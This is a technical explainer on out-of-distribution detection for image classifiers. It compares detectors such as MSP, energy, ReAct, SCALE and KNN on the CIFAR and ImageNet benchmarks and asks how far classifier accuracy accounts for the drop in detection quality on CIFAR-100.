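# Why out-of-distribution detectors perform worse on harder datasets: classifier accuracy and detection quality on CIFAR and ImageNet

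## How a detector uses a classifier, and how each is scored

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognising inputs that a machine-learning model was not trained to handle. Much of the research concerns image classifiers, neural networks that sort pictures into a fixed list of classes. The list has no "none of these" option, so a classifier trained on ten kinds of animal and vehicle will give a photograph of an apple one of those ten labels, and may do so with high confidence. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, and its average confidence was 91%. A detector is an extra step that flags images that belong to none of the classes. Sun, Guo and Li (2021), in *ReAct*, give the example of a self-driving car that meets an object missing from its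 training data. If the system flags the object as unfamiliar, it can warn the driver in time.

In-distribution (ID) images come from the same source and classes as the training set. Out-of-distribution (OOD) images belong to none of those classes. Engineers add a post-hoc detector to a finished classifier without retraining it, so the detector depends heavily on numbers the classifier already computes. Detectors that do well on a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, usually do much worse on one trained on CIFAR-100, a similar set with a hundred classes. A common explanation is that the CIFAR-100 classifier has learned its data less well. Judging that explanation requires knowing which numbers a detector uses.

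### From pixels to a score

A ResNet-18 (a widely used 18-layer network) trained on CIFAR-10 receives a 32-by-32-pixel colour photograph of a dog as 3,072 numbers, with a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel. Each layer recombines the numbers from the layer before. The last layer before the output produces 512 activations, called the penultimate features. None of them is negative, because the network replaces negative values with zero.

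The final step is linear. In the notation of Xu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling for Training Time and Post-hoc Out-of-distribution Detection Enhancement*, it reads

$$z = Wa + b,$$

where $a$ is the feature vector, $W$ holds one row of weights per class and $b$ one constant (a bias) per class. The ten entries of $z$ are the logits, the raw class scores, and the largest of them decides the label. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

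$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_i e^{z_i}}.$$

A detector can compute its score from the classifier's features, logits or probabilities. By the usual convention, a higher score means a more ID-like image, and the detector flags any image that scores below a threshold as OOD.

The simplest score is the one Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed as a baseline, the maximum softmax probability (MSP):

$$S_{\text{MSP}} = \max_k p_k.$$

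Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, went back one step and used the logits themselves. Their energy score, with its one adjustable constant at the usual value of 1, is

$$S_{\text{energy}} = \log \sum_k e^{z_k}.$$

(Strictly, the energy is the negative of this quantity. Flipping the sign makes high values mean ID.)

The MSP measures how far the winning class leads the others, while the energy score also depends on how high the winning logit is. Suppose a classifier with three classes outputs logits of 8, 3 and 1. The MSP is 0.992 and the energy score is 8.01. Subtracting 4 from every logit gives 4, −1 and −3. The MSP is still 0.992, since softmax depends only on the differences between logits, but the energy score drops to 4.01. The two scores are related by $S_{\text{energy}} = \max_k z_k - \log S_{\text{MSP}}$, so when the MSP is close to 1,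 the energy score is almost equal to the top logit.

Liu and colleagues show the same thing with two real images and a CIFAR-10 classifier. The MSP is nearly the same for both images, at 1.0 for a CIFAR-10 photograph and 0.99 for a house number from the SVHN dataset, while the energy scores are 11.19 and 7.11. They chose this pair to illustrate the point. Over the whole of SVHN in the same paper, MSP had a slightly higher AUROC, a measure explained below, than the energy score.

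### Scores that start from the features

Activation-shaping detectors alter the features before computing the logits. Sun, Guo and Li noticed that OOD images tend to set off a few outsized activations in an ImageNet classifier, and that these inflate the logits. Their detector, ReAct, clips every feature at a ceiling $c$,

$$\bar a_j = \min(a_j, c),$$

then computes new logits $W\bar a + b$ and takes the energy score of those. The ceiling comes from ID data. At the setting they found best for ImageNet, 90% of ID activations lie below it. Classifying with the clipped features would cost a little accuracy (73.75% instead of 75.08% on their ImageNet network), but a user can always take the label from the original ones.

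SCALE, from Xu and colleagues, multiplies instead of clipping. For each image it computes the ratio of the sum of all features to the sum of the largest ones, those above the image's own $p$-th percentile $P_p(a)$:

$$r = \frac{\sum_j a_j}{\sum_{a_j > P_p(a)} a_j}, \qquad a' = e^{r} a.$$

SCALE then computes the energy score from the logits $Wa' + b$. Suppose there were only five features and only the largest was above the percentile cutoff. An image with features 2, 2, 2, 2 and 4 has $r = 12/4 = 3$, so SCALE multiplies its features by about 20. An image with features 0, 0, 1, 1 and 10 has the same total but $r = 12/10 = 1.2$, so the multiplier is only 3.3. ID images tend to have the larger ratio, at least on ImageNet with a ResNet, so scaling raises their energy scores by more. SCALE and ReAct thus exploit much the same pattern, in which a few features are much larger than the rest.

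SCALE multiplies all of an image's features by one positive number, so the order of the logits and the predicted label stay the same. This holds exactly only if the biases are zero, an assumption that Kim, Yoon and Jin (2026) state in their analysis of SCALE in *Anti-Coherence Regularized Absolute Scaling for Out-of-Distribution Detection*. ASH, an older, related method, uses the same multiplier but also sets the smaller features to zero. Xu and colleagues found that the zeroing hurts detection and the scaling helps.

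Distance-based detectors skip the logits and ask how far an image's features lie from those of the training images. The nearest-neighbour detector (KNN) of Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, first divides each feature vector by its length, $u = a / \lVert a \rVert$, and then measures the distance to the $k$-th closest training image:

$$S_{\text{KNN}} = -\lVert u - u_{(k)} \rVert.$$

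They used validation data to choose $k = 50$ for CIFAR-10 and $k = 200$ for CIFAR-100. A CIFAR-100 class has only 500 training images, so 200 neighbours is equivalent to 40% of a class.

The Mahalanobis detector, which Lee and colleagues introduced in 2018, replaces individual neighbours with a summary of each class. It fits a bell-shaped (Gaussian) cloud to every class's features and scores an image by its distance to the nearest centre:

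$$S_{\text{Mah}} = -\min_c\, (a - \mu_c)^{\top} \Sigma^{-1} (a - \mu_c).$$

Here $\mu_c$ is the average feature vector of class $c$, and $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the features around their class averages. The inverse of $\Sigma$ gives more weight to deviations in directions where the training images' features vary little. The formula assumes that each class's features follow a Gaussian distribution. In the KNN paper, Sun and colleagues ran a statistical test of this assumption, and the features failed it in every class.

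Another detector, GRAM, computes products between activations within each of many network layers and uses them to find patterns that are abnormal for the training data.

### AUROC and FPR95 on ten scores

Suppose a detector gives five ID images the scores 9, 8, 7, 6 and 3, and five OOD images the scores 5, 4, 2, 1 and 0.

AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random ID image scores higher than a random OOD image, with a tie counting as half. Five ID images and five OOD images make 25 pairs. The ID images at 9, 8, 7 and 6 score higher than all five OOD images, which gives 20 pairs, and the ID image at 3 scores higher than three of them. The ID image therefore scores higher in 23 of the 25 pairs, so the AUROC is 92%, compared with 50% for guessing.

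FPR95 is the share of OOD images that the detector accepts as ID when the threshold lets through 95% of the ID images, so lower is better. With five ID images, accepting at least 95% means accepting all five, so the threshold must be 3. The detector then also accepts two OOD images, those that score 5 and 4, and FPR95 is 40%. AUROC and FPR95 are both imperfect here because of one ID image with a low score. If that image scored 6 instead of 3, AUROC would be 100% and FPR95 would be zero, with the OOD scores unchanged.

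Papers disagree on whether ID or OOD images are the positives. *OpenOOD* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) uses the ID images, as above, and so do Kim and colleagues. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), the successor to that benchmark, uses the OOD images. FPR95 then becomes the share of ID images that the detector wrongly flags while catching 95% of the OOD ones. In the toy set, catching all five OOD images means flagging every image that scores 5 or less. That includes one of the five ID images, so FPR95 is 20% instead of 40%. Hendrycks and Gimpel point out that swapping the two groups and reversing the sign of the scores leaves AUROC unchanged.

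### Four datasets and one protocol

Two of the four ID datasets are CIFAR sets, each with 50,000 training and 10,000 test images. The other two are ImageNet-1K, which has 1,000 classes and about 1.2 million training images, and ImageNet-200, a subset with 200 of those classes. Zhang and colleagues report the accuracies below for classifiers with ordinary training.

| ID dataset | Classes | Training images per class | Image size in pixels | Classifier | ID accuracy |
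|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 5,000 | 32 × 32 | ResNet-18 | 95.06% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 500 | 32 × 32 | ResNet-18 | 77.25% |
| ImageNet-200 | 200 | about 1,200 | 224 × 224 | ResNet-18 | 86.37% |
| ImageNet-1K | 1,000 | about 1,200 | 224 × 224 | ResNet-50 | 76.18% |

The ResNet-18 figures are averages over three training runs, each with 100 passes through the data. For ImageNet-1K, the benchmark uses a pretrained ResNet-50, a deeper network with 2,048 features in its penultimate layer, compared with 512 in ResNet-18.

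Zhang and colleagues built OpenOOD v1.5 because earlier results were hard to compare. They found no consistent choice of datasets across more than 100 papers, and some methods had used the OOD test images for tuning. Their protocol fixes the OOD test sets for each ID dataset and keeps separate validation images for tuning. It also divides the OOD sets into near-OOD, which is harder to detect, and far-OOD, which is easier.

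For a CIFAR-10 classifier, the near-OOD images come from CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small ImageNet pictures. For a CIFAR-100 classifier, they come from CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet. The far-OOD sets are the same for both: handwritten digits (MNIST), house numbers (SVHN), surface patterns (Textures) and scenes (Places365). The benchmark excludes pictures that overlap with CIFAR classes, including 1,203 from Tiny ImageNet in the CIFAR-10 benchmark. For both ImageNet datasets, the near-OOD sets are SSB-hard, which has 49,000 images in 980 categories from a larger version of ImageNet, and NINCO, which has 5,879 hand-selected images. The far-OOD sets are iNaturalist (plants), Textures and OpenImage-O (varied web photographs).

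These choices limit what a comparison between datasets can show. The far-OOD comparison between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 is well controlled, since the OOD images are the same and only the classifier and its ID images change. The near-OOD comparison is less controlled because each CIFAR dataset serves as an OOD test set for the other. Nearly everything differs between CIFAR and ImageNet, including the meaning of "near". The CIFAR grouping follows image content, whereas for ImageNet, with its thousand assorted classes, Zhang and colleagues sorted the OOD sets by how badly detectors did on them. Near-OOD detection on ImageNet is therefore harder than far-OOD detection by construction.

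Tuning may also bias the comparison slightly, because the OOD validation images for CIFAR come from held-out categories of Tiny ImageNet, a near-OOD source, while those for ImageNet are 1,763 images from OpenImage-O, a far-OOD source.

### Three abilities and a hypothesis

ID accuracy is the fraction of ID images that a classifier puts in the right class. It doesn't measure whether the classifier is less confident about the images it gets wrong, which would help a user catch its mistakes, or whether OOD images get lower scores than ID images. Hendrycks and Gimpel treated catching mistakes and catching OOD images as separate problems, although they used MSP for both.

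A classifier can have one of the three abilities without the others. A classifier of dog breeds might confuse half the breeds and still give every house number a low score, or it might name every breed correctly and be just as confident about the house numbers. Improving one ability can even worsen another. Low confidence on a misclassified dog helps a user find mistakes, but it lowers the OOD detector's AUROC, because the dog is an ID image and should score high.

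There is some evidence that MSP separates right from wrong predictions less well when the classifier is less accurate. Hendrycks and Gimpel measured this separation and got an AUROC of 97% on MNIST (1.7% classifier error), 93% on CIFAR-10 (5% error) and 87% on CIFAR-100 (21% error). These results cover only three datasets and only ID images.

Accuracy under distribution shift is a separate measure of how often a classifier still gives the right label when images of the classes it was trained on come from a new source. For example, *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) tested CIFAR-10 models on newly collected pictures of the same ten classes.

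The link between learning and OOD detection is harder to establish. When Kim and colleagues tested a refinement of SCALE on CIFAR-100, it performed worse than several simpler detectors, and most methods did noticeably worse than on CIFAR-10. They suspect that 500 images per class are too few for the classifier to learn features that distinguish images well, and they cite results on MNIST as suggestive evidence. Neither CIFAR dataset has a class for digits, yet the energy score's AUROC on MNIST is 99.43% with their CIFAR-10 classifier and 78.22% with their CIFAR-100 classifier. If digits are equally unfamiliar to both classifiers, the difference would seem to come from the features.

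The general hypothesis is that a classifier that learns its data less well gives a detector worse signals. If ID accuracy measures how well a classifier has learned, detectors should perform about as poorly with the ImageNet-1K classifier, at 76.18%, as with the CIFAR-100 one, at 77.25%. If learning depends instead on the number of images per class, detectors should perform better with the ImageNet-1K classifier, since ImageNet-1K has more than twice as many images per class as CIFAR-100.

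## Benchmark scores on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet compared

Zhang and colleagues ran about 20 post-hoc detectors on the same four classifiers. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Park, Jung and colleagues, 2026) gives the average AUROC of many of these detectors over all the OOD test sets for each ID dataset. The table below shows the average AUROC for six detectors and the classifiers' accuracy, all in percent. The SCALE figures come from separate tests by Kim and colleagues, who did not use ImageNet-200.

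| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 | ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ID accuracy | 95.06 | 77.25 | 86.37 | 76.18 |
| AUROC: MSP | 89.83 | 78.60 | 87.41 | 81.55 |
| AUROC: energy | 90.00 | 80.15 | 87.51 | 84.03 |
| AUROC: KNN | 92.19 | 81.66 | 88.52 | 82.55 |
| AUROC: Mahalanobis | 87.88 | 65.82 | 69.60 | 66.72 |
| AUROC: ReAct | 89.31 | 80.52 | 88.13 | 87.15 |
| AUROC: ASH | 77.42 | 79.79 | 89.29 | 88.71 |
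| AUROC: SCALE | 86.21 | 80.64 | – | 90.24 |

Six of the seven detectors do worse on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10. MSP, energy, KNN and ReAct each lose 9 to 11 points, SCALE loses about 6, and Mahalanobis loses 22. ASH gains 2 points, but its CIFAR-10 score is unusually low. In Kim and colleagues' tests, when the threshold is set to accept 95% of ID images, MSP also accepts 52% of OOD images with the CIFAR-10 classifier and 81% with the CIFAR-100 classifier.

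MSP's AUROC drops more on far-OOD images than on near-OOD images when the classifier is trained on CIFAR-100 instead of CIFAR-10. In Zhang and colleagues' results, it falls from 90.73% to 77.76% on far-OOD images and from 88.03% to 80.27% on near-OOD images. A change in the OOD images cannot explain the far-OOD drop, because both classifiers are tested on the same far-OOD sets. With the CIFAR-100 classifier, MSP has more trouble with the digits, house numbers, textures and scenes in those sets, which are supposed to be easier to detect, than with pictures of objects much like those in the training set.

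*FOOD* (Amit, Levy and colleagues, 2020) gives an early version of the accuracy explanation. Its detector replaces the classifier's last layer with one that models each class as a Gaussian, and adds an output trained to recognise artificial OOD images. With SVHN house numbers as the OOD images, it reached an AUROC of 99.5% when the ID dataset was CIFAR-10 and 95.5% when it was CIFAR-100. Amit and colleagues noted that networks tend to classify CIFAR-100 much less accurately, and wrote that "this can affect the OOD detector's performance".

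They made the remark in passing and ran no experiment that varied accuracy. Their results also show how much depends on the detector. Starting from the same CIFAR-100 networks, MSP reached only 79.3% on SVHN, 16 points below the full method. (The full method fine-tunes the network, so it isn't purely post-hoc.)

### Two classifiers of equal accuracy

Detection scores are higher on ImageNet-1K than on CIFAR-100, although the two columns should match if accuracy determined how well a detector works. The difference is less than one point for the distance-based detectors, KNN and Mahalanobis, but 3 points for MSP, 4 for energy, 7 for ReAct, 9 for ASH and almost 10 for SCALE. Kim and colleagues' own MSP scores, 77.95% and 81.21%, differ by about as much as those in the table.

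ImageNet-1K can look harder or easier than CIFAR-10, depending on the detector. SCALE does better on ImageNet-1K, although the CIFAR-10 classifier is 19 points more accurate. MSP, by contrast, scores 8 points higher on CIFAR-10.

SCALE does worse than plain MSP on CIFAR-10, so comparing datasets by SCALE alone favors ImageNet. A fairer comparison might use the best detector for each dataset. Among the post-hoc detectors that Park et al. and Kim et al. tested, the highest averages are 92.46% on CIFAR-10, 82.22% on CIFAR-100, 89.68% on ImageNet-200 and 90.65% on ImageNet-1K. Choosing detectors by their test scores slightly inflates the result for every dataset, but hardly enough to matter here. CIFAR-10 and the two ImageNet datasets are within 3 points of one another, and CIFAR-100 is about 7 points below the lowest of them. ImageNet-1K has the least accurate classifier of the four, but its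 score is within 2 points of CIFAR-10's.

The averages also conceal a difference between near-OOD and far-OOD images. These are the scores for the two classifiers of equal accuracy, with the SCALE figures averaged from Kim and colleagues' results for single OOD sets:

| AUROC (%) | CIFAR-100, near | ImageNet-1K, near | CIFAR-100, far | ImageNet-1K, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 80.27 | 76.02 | 77.76 | 85.23 |
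| KNN | 80.18 | 71.10 | 82.40 | 90.18 |
| SCALE | 79.86 | 81.25 | 81.03 | 96.23 |

KNN's averages for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet are nearly equal in the first table because two differences cancel out. On ImageNet, it scores 9 points lower on the near-OOD sets and 8 points higher on the far-OOD sets. SCALE's higher average on ImageNet comes almost entirely from far-OOD images. Its near-OOD score is about 80% or 81% on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet and 81.50% on CIFAR-10, so it detects near-OOD images about equally well with all three classifiers.

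The gap between CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K also depends on how FPR95 is defined. Zhang and colleagues' benchmark uses it for the share of ID images wrongly flagged as OOD, and MSP's results are nearly the same on CIFAR-100 (57.40%) and ImageNet-1K (57.14%). Kim and colleagues' tests use it for the share of OOD images accepted as ID, and MSP does clearly worse on CIFAR-100 (80.53%) than on ImageNet-1K (68.59%). This second version sets the threshold so that the lowest-scoring 5% of ID images fall below it, so ID images with very low scores may partly explain the worse result on CIFAR-100.

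These results rule out a simple rule that converts accuracy into detection quality for every detector. They are weaker evidence against the broader idea that a classifier gives a detector worse signals when it has learned its data badly, because two classifiers with equal accuracy may not have learned equally well. Random guessing would be right 1% of the time on CIFAR-100 and 0.1% of the time on ImageNet-1K. A network with 75% accuracy on 1,000 classes, including several breeds of dog, may well have learned richer features than one with the same accuracy on 100 classes. But anyone who defends the accuracy explanation this way is no longer using ID accuracy to measure learning, and needs another measure that can be checked independently of the detection scores.

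The second comparison is between ImageNet-200 and ImageNet-1K, which share OOD test sets. The ImageNet-200 classifier is 10 points more accurate, and MSP and KNN both score about 6 points higher on that dataset, as the accuracy explanation would predict. ReAct scores only 1 point higher, and ASH gains less than that. On far-OOD images, ASH does slightly worse with the more accurate classifier, at 93.90% compared with 95.74%. As in the first comparison, MSP and KNN scores rise with accuracy, while scores for the activation-shaping detectors, ReAct and ASH, change little.

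### Digits and textures

Testing classifiers on the same OOD images gives a clearer comparison than averaging over different collections. In Kim and colleagues' tests on the MNIST digits, MSP's AUROC falls from 97.51% with the CIFAR-10 classifier to 74.45% with the CIFAR-100 classifier, and the energy score's AUROC falls similarly. At the threshold that accepts 95% of ID images, the energy score accepts 3% of the digits with the CIFAR-10 classifier and 84% with the CIFAR-100 classifier. No detector they tried exceeded 82% AUROC on the digits with the CIFAR-100 classifier.

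MSP scores 23 points lower on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10 when MNIST is the out-of-distribution set, compared with 10 or 11 points lower on each of the other three far-OOD sets. Leaving MNIST out would shrink the average gap from 11.6 points to 9.3, so MNIST accounts for only part of it.

Kim and colleagues suspect that the features are the problem, but an experiment in *OODD* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the features contain the necessary information and that ordinary detectors fail to use it. The method starts from a version of KNN. As test images arrive, it stores the features of those that look least like the training data, up to 512 of them for CIFAR-100, and then lowers the score of any image whose features resemble the stored ones. The classifier doesn't change, so its accuracy stays at 77.25%.

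With this addition, the far-OOD AUROC rises from 82.40% to 93.64% on CIFAR-100 and from 92.96% to 95.77% on CIFAR-10, so the gap shrinks from 10.6 points to 2.1. Detection seems to improve greatly on the digit datasets, SVHN and MNIST. In a separate experiment, Yang and colleagues fed the detector one far-OOD set after another, and the sets that came first scored 91.80% (Textures), 85.16% (Places365) and 98.69% (SVHN). If those scores also hold for the main test, MNIST must score about 99% to give the four-set average of 93.64%.

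This task is easier than the usual one because the detector learns from the stream it is judged on, whereas a typical post-hoc detector gets no examples of the OOD images. Near-OOD detection also improves much less, with AUROC on CIFAR-100 rising from 80.18% to 82.10%. Still, the result suggests that the CIFAR-100 features do distinguish digits and house numbers from ID images, but in ways that a detector has trouble finding without examples.

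Textures is the only OOD set that all the benchmarks share, so Kim and colleagues' results on it allow a partly controlled comparison of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

| AUROC on Textures (%) | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 88.30 | 78.07 | 80.47 |
| Energy | 87.74 | 79.33 | 86.74 |
| ReAct | 86.62 | 80.55 | 91.62 |
| SCALE | 82.71 | 81.28 | 96.73 |

The MSP scores roughly fit the accuracy explanation, since the most accurate classifier scores high and the other two have similar, lower scores. The SCALE scores don't fit it, because the two CIFAR classifiers differ by 18 points in accuracy but only 1.4 points in AUROC. From CIFAR-100 to ImageNet-1K, accuracy hardly changes, yet SCALE's AUROC rises by 15 points. MSP scores about the same on those two datasets, so SCALE's advantage on ImageNet doesn't come only from easier OOD collections, such as the plant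 photographs of iNaturalist, on which it reaches 98.00%.

The control is only partial because the classifiers receive the photographs at different sizes. At 32 by 32 pixels, the weave of a cloth or the grain of wood may disappear, and what is left could resemble a blurred background in an ID image. The ID images also differ, and AUROC depends on them as much as on the textures.

### What else differs between the datasets

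Activation-shaping detectors depend on how activity spreads over the penultimate features, so the choice of network could strongly affect their scores. The ImageNet-1K classifier is a ResNet-50, while the other three are ResNet-18s. High scores don't require a ResNet-50, since ReAct and ASH reach 88% and 89% on ImageNet-200 with a ResNet-18, compared with about 80% on CIFAR-100 with the same type of network. But the ImageNet-200 classifier is also 9 points more accurate than the CIFAR-100 one. Training on ImageNet doesn't guarantee a good result with SCALE either. Its average AUROC is only 63.58% on Swin-B, an ImageNet classifier that is a transformer rather than a ResNet.

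Image size remains a confound even with ImageNet-200, because an ImageNet network receives 49 times as many pixels per image as a CIFAR network. No column of the first table combines ImageNet's classes with CIFAR's resolution, so the table cannot show how much of the difference comes from the extra detail.

The OOD sets also complicate the comparison, though part of their effect can be estimated. Near-OOD sets make up two of the five sets for ImageNet and two of the six for CIFAR. SCALE scores 9.6 points higher on ImageNet-1K than on CIFAR-100, and giving the near and far groups equal weight on both would reduce that gap to 8.3 points. Zhang and colleagues chose hard near-OOD sets for ImageNet, which lowers its near-OOD scores and so can't explain the gap. There is no clear answer to whether ImageNet's far-OOD sets are easier in an absolute sense, because how easy a set is depends on the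 classifier and its ID images.

Tuning may matter more than any of these. Park and colleagues divided each feature vector by its length before computing the usual scores. This raised ReAct's AUROC from 89.31% to 92.10% on CIFAR-10 but lowered it from 88.13% to 62.34% on ImageNet-200. Normalising the features on both datasets therefore widened the gap between them from about 1 point to about 30. Park and colleagues think that the length of the feature vector carries useful information on ImageNet but is mostly noise on CIFAR-10. Their results suggest that using one setting for all datasets would be no fairer than using a separate one for each.

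Separate tuning also has weaknesses. Kim and colleagues used validation images to choose SCALE's percentile cutoff from seven values between 65 and 95. The best cutoff was 85 for ImageNet-1K with a ResNet-50 and 65 for CIFAR-10. Because 65 was the lowest value they tried, an even lower cutoff might have done better on CIFAR-10. SCALE's score there may therefore be somewhat too low, which would exaggerate its surprising advantage on ImageNet. Results for a single method can also differ widely. ASH averages 77.42% on CIFAR-10 in the first table and 85.23% in the version that Kim and colleagues ran.

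Differences between training runs matter less, at least for MSP. Across Zhang and colleagues' three training runs, MSP's far-OOD AUROC had a standard deviation of about 0.4 points on both CIFAR datasets, much smaller than a drop of 13 points. For ASH on CIFAR-10, the standard deviation was 2.6 points. Kim and colleagues used a single trained network for each CIFAR dataset, and both groups used a single ResNet-50 for ImageNet-1K, so the ImageNet-1K column has no estimate of this variation.

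The far-OOD comparison between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 avoids most of these difficulties, and most detectors still have a lower AUROC on CIFAR-100. But CIFAR-100 has more classes and fewer images per class, so accuracy is not the only thing that changes.

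## How misclassified images lower a detector's score

A benchmark's ID test set includes images that the classifier gets wrong, and a detector should accept these too. MSP tends to give them low scores, because classifiers often have low confidence when they pick the wrong class. A less accurate classifier gets more ID images wrong, so its AUROC can be lower even if its correctly classified images and the OOD images get the same scores as they would with a more accurate classifier.

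### Splitting AUROC into two parts

Let $a$ be the ID accuracy, $A_{\text{correct}}$ the AUROC computed with only the correctly classified ID images (correct-versus-OOD), and $A_{\text{incorrect}}$ the AUROC computed with only the misclassified ones (incorrect-versus-OOD). Then

$$\text{AUROC} = a\,A_{\text{correct}} + (1-a)\,A_{\text{incorrect}}.$$

Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, derive this from the law of total probability. Counting pairs shows why it is exact. With $n$ ID images and $m$ OOD images, AUROC is the number of pairs in which the ID image scores higher (a tie counts as half), divided by $nm$. Every pair contains one ID image, which the classifier labelled either correctly or wrongly, so the number splits into two sums, $T_c$ and $T_w$, with no pair missing or counted twice. If the classifier is right on $n_c$ images and wrong on $n_w$,

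$$\frac{T_c + T_w}{nm} = \frac{n_c}{n}\cdot\frac{T_c}{n_c m} + \frac{n_w}{n}\cdot\frac{T_w}{n_w m}.$$

Here $n_c/n$ is the accuracy and $T_c/(n_c m)$ is the correct-versus-OOD AUROC. The formula holds for any detector and any score distributions, as long as the accuracy and the AUROC are computed on the same test images.

We can check this with the ten toy scores used earlier, which have an AUROC of 92%. Suppose the classifier mislabelled only the lowest-scoring ID image, the one at 3, so its accuracy is 80%. The four correct images score higher than every OOD image, so their AUROC is 100%. The misclassified image scores higher than three of the five OOD images, so its AUROC is 60%. The weighted average is 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 60 = 92%, the same as before.

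The identity still holds for an average over several OOD sets, but not in general for a median.

FPR95 splits in the same way under one of its two definitions. If the threshold is set to catch 95% of OOD images, the threshold depends only on the OOD scores, and the share of ID images wrongly flagged is again an average weighted by accuracy. Under the other definition, the threshold is set to accept 95% of ID images, so the detector can reject only 5% of them. The benchmark's CIFAR-10 classifier misclassifies just under 5% of its test images, so a detector could reject every mistake and still meet the requirement. The CIFAR-100 classifier misclassifies 22.75%, so the detector has to accept at least 78% of those mistakes. If the mistakes have low scores, the threshold must be low too, and the detector accepts more OOD images. This may partly explain why MSP accepted so many more OOD images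 with the CIFAR-100 classifier in Kim and colleagues' tests.

### What the two parts measure in practice

*A noisy elephant in the room* (Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund, 2024) measured both parts for 20 detectors on 396 small classifiers, most of which were trained on partly wrong labels. MSP's median incorrect-versus-OOD AUROC was about 50%, so it was typically no better than chance at telling the classifier's mistakes from OOD images. For every detector, this AUROC had little or no correlation with the classifier's accuracy.

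Only four of the 20 detectors had a median of 60% or more on misclassified images. These were GRAM, Mahalanobis, a version of Mahalanobis that also uses earlier layers, and ViM, which combines the energy score with a measure of how unusual the features are. The other 16, including KNN, had medians of 55% or less.

Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, repeated the measurement on 56 ImageNet-1K classifiers that share the ResNet-50 design but differ in training. They singled out three detectors, with these results in percent:

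| Detector | Correct-versus-OOD AUROC | Incorrect-versus-OOD AUROC | Correct-versus-incorrect AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 90.72 | 67.70 | 84.75 |
| KNN | 89.13 | 83.96 | 63.15 |
| GRAM | 89.67 | 89.66 | 50.03 |

The last column measures how well each score separates the classifier's right answers from its wrong ones, using only ID images. MSP does this best and has by far the largest gap between the first two columns. GRAM's score contains almost no information about whether the classifier is right, and its AUROC is the same for correctly classified and misclassified ID images. On correctly classified images, the three detectors are within 2 points of one another.

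Across the 21 detectors Krumpl and colleagues tested, the gap between the two parts was about 10 points. It almost disappeared for networks trained with MixUp or CutMix, which combine pairs of training images. With the standard ResNet-50, every detector did better than chance on the misclassified images.

The two studies' incorrect-versus-OOD AUROCs differ by almost 18 points for MSP and by about 29 points or more for KNN. KNN doesn't use the classifier's confidence, so the cause is probably not specific to MSP.

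Label noise is one possible explanation. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues found that wrong labels spread at random over the training images make a classifier less confident on all ID images, which could bring those images' scores closer to the scores of OOD images. But MSP was near chance for both accurate and inaccurate classifiers, so label noise is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

The number of classes may also matter. The small classifiers had 10 to 100 classes, while the ImageNet classifier has 1,000. An ImageNet classifier that mistakes one dog breed for another may still put most of its probability on two or three breeds, but it could spread its probability over dozens of classes when shown an unfamiliar object. The misclassified dog would then get a higher MSP than the unfamiliar object. Neither study tests this.

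The choice of OOD images matters. Yang and colleagues built their ImageNet-OOD test set from the larger collection that ImageNet-1K came from. They removed ambiguous classes by hand, leaving 31,807 images in 637 new classes that look much like ImageNet-1K photographs. On this set, MSP's AUROC was 86.9% for correctly classified images but 54.7% for misclassified ones. Some of Krumpl and colleagues' OOD sets, by contrast, consist of handwritten digits, small pictures of clothing or synthetic images. Using an ImageNet classifier therefore doesn't guarantee an AUROC well above chance for misclassified images.

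Humblot-Renaux and colleagues saw something similar when they fine-tuned ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50s on some bird species or aircraft models and used images of the left-out species or aircraft as OOD data. All 20 detectors separated misclassified images from OOD images poorly.

For the benchmark's CIFAR classifiers, 50% is perhaps the better guess for MSP, since many of the 396 small classifiers were also trained on CIFAR images. But most of those were trained with noisy labels, unlike the benchmark's classifiers, so it makes sense to try both 50% and 67.70%.

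### How much of the CIFAR gap comes from accuracy alone

Suppose MSP's two parts stay fixed at the values Krumpl and colleagues found, 90.72% and 67.70%, while accuracy falls from 95% to 77%, about the difference between the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 classifiers. AUROC goes from

$$0.95 \times 90.72 + 0.05 \times 67.70 = 89.6$$

to

$$0.77 \times 90.72 + 0.23 \times 67.70 = 85.4,$$

a drop of about 4 points. If the second part is 50% instead, AUROC falls from 88.7% to 81.4%, or about 7 points.

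The measured gap for MSP is larger, about 11.6 points in Kim and colleagues' tests. For lower accuracy alone to explain all of it, the incorrect-versus-OOD AUROC would have to be about 26%, meaning that misclassified images would score lower than OOD images in roughly three out of four pairs. Both studies found much higher typical values, so some of the gap must come from worse separation between test images and OOD images. The separation is most likely worse for correctly classified images, which make up more than three quarters of the CIFAR-100 test set. This calculation is only an illustration because it applies ImageNet values to CIFAR classifiers.

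The calculation can also start from the benchmark's own results. Given MSP's average AUROC, the classifier's accuracy and an assumed incorrect-versus-OOD AUROC, the identity gives the correct-versus-OOD AUROC that MSP must have had:

| Assumed incorrect-versus-OOD AUROC (%) | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 91.9 | 87.0 | 91.4 |
| 67.70 | 91.0 | 81.8 | 85.9 |

Correctly classified images are harder to tell from OOD images on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10, by about 5 or 9 points depending on the assumption. If we assume that the detector separates misclassified images from OOD images better, then the correctly classified images must account for more of the gap between the two datasets.

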